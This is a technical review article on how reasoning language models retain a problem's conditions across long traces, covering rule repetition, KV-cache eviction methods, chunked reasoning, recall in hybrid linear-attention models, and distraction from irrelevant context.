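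To bring the rules closer to the answer, they added "Wait" and a copy of the rules at the end of the trace:

| Model | All rules obeyed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% → 21.7% | 31.7% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% → 59.3% | 70.0% → 63.8% |

A third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, lost more accuracy than the modest amount Fu and colleagues describe. Its correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, while the share of individual rules it obeyed rose by less than a percentage point.

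The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. "Wait" may have led the models to reconsider solutions that were already right, or the repeated rules may have drawn attention away from the problem, which is what Qi and colleagues suspected in their study of constraints. Adding "Wait" alone would test the first explanation, and repeating the whole question instead of only the rules would test the second. For now, repeating the rules makes sense for a model like Qwen3-32B when a response in the wrong format is useless, but it did more harm than good in the two small models.

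### Deciding what to keep in the cache

A long trace also takes up memory. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Distill-Llama-8B may write 32,000 tokens on a hard problem, and that its key-value cache then needs 4.1 gigabytes on top of the 15.5 for the model itself. *RoCoKV* (2026) points out that in reasoning, most of the cache holds the trace rather than the prompt. Many systems therefore evict vectors, permanently deleting them. If they evict the vectors at the question's "5" before the model has copied that number, the model can no longer read it.

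Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, inspected the attention maps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 problems by hand, looking for patterns that a system could use to decide what to evict. In 20% to 25% of the maps, they found what they call milestone tokens, which attract strong attention for a while and then fade for good. The "12" in the pens trace would be one, since nothing refers to it after the subtraction. In 1% to 2% of the maps, they found what they call phoenix tokens, which went almost unread for more than 128 steps and then became important again. These were nearly always in the question. The "5" would be one, and a rule that deletes tokens that have recently attracted little attention could delete it just before the model has to use it.

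The caching method RaaS keeps every prompt token and evicts the tokens from the reasoning trace that have gone longest without notable attention. In four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a cache of 1,024 tokens was generally enough to match the accuracy of the full cache. RaaS did badly with much smaller caches because the prompt took up most of the space. When an older method kept only 128 tokens, the model started correctly, lost track of its reasoning and kept trying again until it reached the length limit.

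R-KV looks for repetition instead. It scores each cached token $i$ by

$$Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1-\lambda) R_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

where $I_i$ is the token's importance, based on the attention it receives from the last eight tokens, and $R_i$ is its redundancy, based on how closely its key resembles the other keys in the cache. Suppose the question's "5" has an importance of 0.002 and a redundancy of 0.0005, while a sentence that the model has written many times has values of 0.004 and 0.0012. The scores are −0.00025 and −0.00068, so R-KV keeps the "5" even though it gets half as much attention. Cai and colleagues show why this matters with a trace that keeps returning to the same conclusion about 3 students leaving early. Each repetition attends to earlier ones, so a method that looks only at attention fills the cache with copies.

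With R-KV, R1-Distill-Llama-8B needed 10% of the cache to match the full cache on AIME 2024, which is the paper's headline figure, and 34% on MATH-500. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed 25% on AIME 2024 and 54% on MATH-500.

### The question as the fragile part

These methods differ in how they rank the trace and also in whether they protect the question. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, separated the two. They compared several methods with the cache limited to about a quarter of a typical trace, first as designed and then with a rule never to evict the prompt. Two of the methods involve no ranking at all: one keeps the most recent tokens, and the other keeps tokens at random, separately for each head. The table shows accuracy without and with the rule:

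| What the method keeps | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with high recent attention (SnapKV) | 70.3% → 82.9% | 44.2% → 66.7% |
| Important, non-redundant tokens (R-KV) | 81.0% → 81.2% | 63.6% → 65.5% |
| Tokens with widely varying values (VaSE) | 80.9% → 81.2% | 56.2% → 66.4% |
| The most recent tokens | 24.6% → 84.3% | 32.3% → 65.8% |
| Random tokens | 45.9% → 87.4% | 43.4% → 67.8% |
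| Everything (full cache) | 93.9% | 70.7% |

Once the question was protected, random selection did at least as well as any of these rankings. The rule most helped the methods that had been losing most of the question. R-KV, which already kept more of it than SnapKV or VaSE, gained little.

The collapse of the last two methods without the rule may exaggerate how much the question matters. If those runs also deleted the first tokens of the text, which act as attention sinks, some of the damage came from losing the sinks rather than the content of the question. SnapKV always keeps the sinks, so its gains of 12.6 and 22.5 points are clearer evidence of the question's role.

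Dang and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no loss when they deleted the question after the model's first answer, but they left the whole trace in place. Eviction often starts before the model has an answer and removes much of the trace as well. Both results make sense if the model needs at least one readable copy of each condition until it has used that condition.

Information in the trace is less easily lost because the model repeats what it is still using and because every attention head has its own copy of each token. To study the effect of these copies, Wang and colleagues planted a value such as "zq = 4729" in real traces, controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it, and asked for the value 1,536 tokens later. The model retrieved it in 3% of trials when only the best head kept it, and in 1% when only the next best did. It succeeded in 60% of trials when both heads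 kept the value, 83% with three heads and 99% with all eight.

Random eviction fails when a fact appears only once. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. The model never reproduced it with random eviction, but did so 84% of the time with R-KV. If each round keeps 90% of the tokens, for instance, a token's chance of surviving all 57 rounds in a given head is $0.9^{57}$, or about 0.25%. A condition in the question that the model hasn't yet restated also appears only once, so there is reason to protect the question from eviction whichever method is used on the trace.

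The paper's claim that a random cut loses nothing important is too strong. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 6.5 points lower after a random cut than with the full cache. Protecting the whole prompt also takes up much of the cache when the prompt is long. On LiveCodeBench, where prompts average 557 tokens and the longest fill up to half the cache, a method that predicts future attention beat random choice by about 3 points with Qwen3-32B.

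Eviction can also make the model write more. *AbridgeKV* (2026) found that a model using R-KV wrote 40% to 69% more tokens than with the full cache and took longer to finish a problem. *SkipKV* (2025) suggests that eviction may leave fragments of a correct result in the cache, which lead the model to check it again. *AvoKV-E* (2026) says that a wrong eviction can cause loops and missing final answers. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) also found longer traces at small cache sizes, although attention-based eviction worked well in the reasoning models it tested and sometimes beat the full cache. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) argues that deleting irrelevant tokens leaves more attention for the rest, which makes that result plausible.

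Keeping the entire question in the cache is the best-supported way to keep it available to open reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters when questions are short. Evaluations of cache eviction should also measure total tokens per solved problem, since the model may write more tokens and offset the memory saved on each one.

### Clearing old reasoning

A system can also drop the old reasoning all at once and start again from the question. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trains models to do this with a method called Delethink. The model reasons in chunks of a fixed size, for example 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the system clears the context and supplies a fresh prompt followed by a short carryover, such as the last few tokens of the previous chunk. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to put what it will need into the carryover.

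This saves a lot of computation. In an ordinary trace of 96,000 tokens, attention compares about $96{,}000^2/2$, or 4.6 billion, pairs of tokens. Ignoring the prompt and carryovers, twelve chunks of 8,000 tokens require $12 \times 8{,}000^2/2$, or 384 million, comparisons, a twelfth as many.

The question also stays close to the text being generated. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token question would receive 2.5% of it at the end of an 8,000-token context, compared with 0.2% after 96,000 tokens of uninterrupted reasoning. Each new chunk repeats the question, so its conditions remain available, but any interim result that the model leaves out of the carryover is lost.

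Models without such training lose some accuracy when old reasoning is dropped. Wang and colleagues tested a close equivalent, which keeps the prompt and a sliding window of recent tokens. With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 84.3% on MATH-500, 9.6 points below its score with the full cache. Phi-4-reasoning lost less, scoring 88.4% instead of 92.2%. Clearing is therefore better suited to models that have learned to carry their results forward.

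### Hybrid models and long-range recall

In an ordinary transformer, the question's vectors stay fixed for as long as the cache keeps them. Hybrid linear-attention models save memory by giving this up in most layers. A linear-attention layer keeps one table of numbers $S_t$ of fixed size and updates it at every token. In one common design,

$$S_t = \operatorname{diag}(\lambda)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

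where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value of the current token and $\lambda$ holds decay factors. With a factor of 0.999, 37% of a token's contribution remains after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. To retrieve distant information, these models depend on the few ordinary attention layers they retain.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found that training on written reasoning can damage those layers. They tested how often HypeNet-9B, a hybrid model made by converting a transformer, could find one fact hidden in a long text:

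| Version of HypeNet-9B | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.2% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning | 89.0% | 64.2% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| The same, with old query and key matrices restored | 92.6% | 100.0% | 44.0% | 19.6% |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions instead | 86.4% | 97.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions improved recall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. Restoring the query and key matrices, which determine where an attention head reads, recovered some of the lost recall. In the smaller HypeNet-2B, restoring the value matrices instead lowered recall further. Together, these results are good evidence that the model had stopped reading the distant fact.

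Zhou and colleagues explain the damage with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the training signal on attention weights shrinks exponentially with distance when each reasoning step depends only on the one before. But in their own data, words recurred over longer distances in reasoning text than in ordinary prose (a decay length of about 172 tokens, compared with 115), so it is not obvious that reasoning text teaches a model to read more locally.

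Fine-tuning on reasoning traces doesn't always damage recall either. After training on a different collection of traces, HypeNet-5B found a harder kind of hidden fact in 91.4% of 256K-token texts, up from 75.2%. Developers who fine-tune converted hybrid models on reasoning should therefore test recall at the lengths they intend to use. HypeNet-9B improved at 32K tokens, so the results give no reason to worry about a short question followed by a trace of ordinary length. They also don't cover Qwen3.5 or Kimi Linear, whose developers trained them as hybrids from the start.

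### Other text in the context

Worked examples in a prompt can interfere with the question that follows. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a problem about jars of sprinkles after an example in which each jar holds 160 quarters. The model multiplied six jars by 160, a number found only in the example.

They noticed that such tokens affect the output before they have absorbed much information from the surrounding text. Their method detects this from a token's attention weight on itself. If that weight exceeds $1/i$, where $i$ is the token's position in its example, the method repairs the problem with attention knockout, which stops the model's output from attending to that token in that layer. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more correct answers.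 Llama-3-70B gained one answer on AQuA and none on GSM8K. The larger model seems to have little trouble with examples, so the method is mainly useful for small models that need them.

Even text that the model recognises as irrelevant can change how it reasons. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five recent models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems in several settings. In one, a long extract from Shakespeare came before the problem. In another, the prompt contained two unrelated problems:

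| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | After Shakespeare | Two problems | Reasoning tokens, alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 52.8% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.0% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

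All five models reasoned less and got fewer problems right, but shorter reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the study's largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, on GPQA-Diamond after an earlier, unrelated exchange, and its accuracy there fell by only 0.9 points.

Losing the question is an unlikely explanation. The problem came after the Shakespeare text, right next to the trace, and Rodionov and colleagues found no sign in Qwen3-32B's traces that it had misunderstood the task. The model mainly cut back on checking. On MATH-500, it reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner than without the Shakespeare text, but the part of the trace after that answer shrank by 36%.

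To rule out differences in the traces themselves, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before it. The researchers don't explain this difference in terms of layers or heads.

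Asking for maximum effort didn't restore the length of the reasoning, but it recovered some accuracy in two of three models. On problems that followed Shakespeare text, Gemma's score rose from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen3.5's from 67.8% to 70.5%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Fine-tuning did more for length than for accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on problems with irrelevant text kept its reasoning almost at full length, but irrelevant text still lowered its MATH-500 score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points before the training.

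Removing irrelevant text from the context works at least as well as compensating for it. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning traces that models had written with a Shakespeare extract in the context, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the models continue. Gemma reached 68.3% with the extract still in the context and 71.8% without it, while Qwen3.5 reached 68.5% and 69.3%. The simplest precaution is to give each unrelated problem its own context. All five models tested with two problems in one prompt, including large open models and at least one commercial model, scored 10 to 20 points lower.
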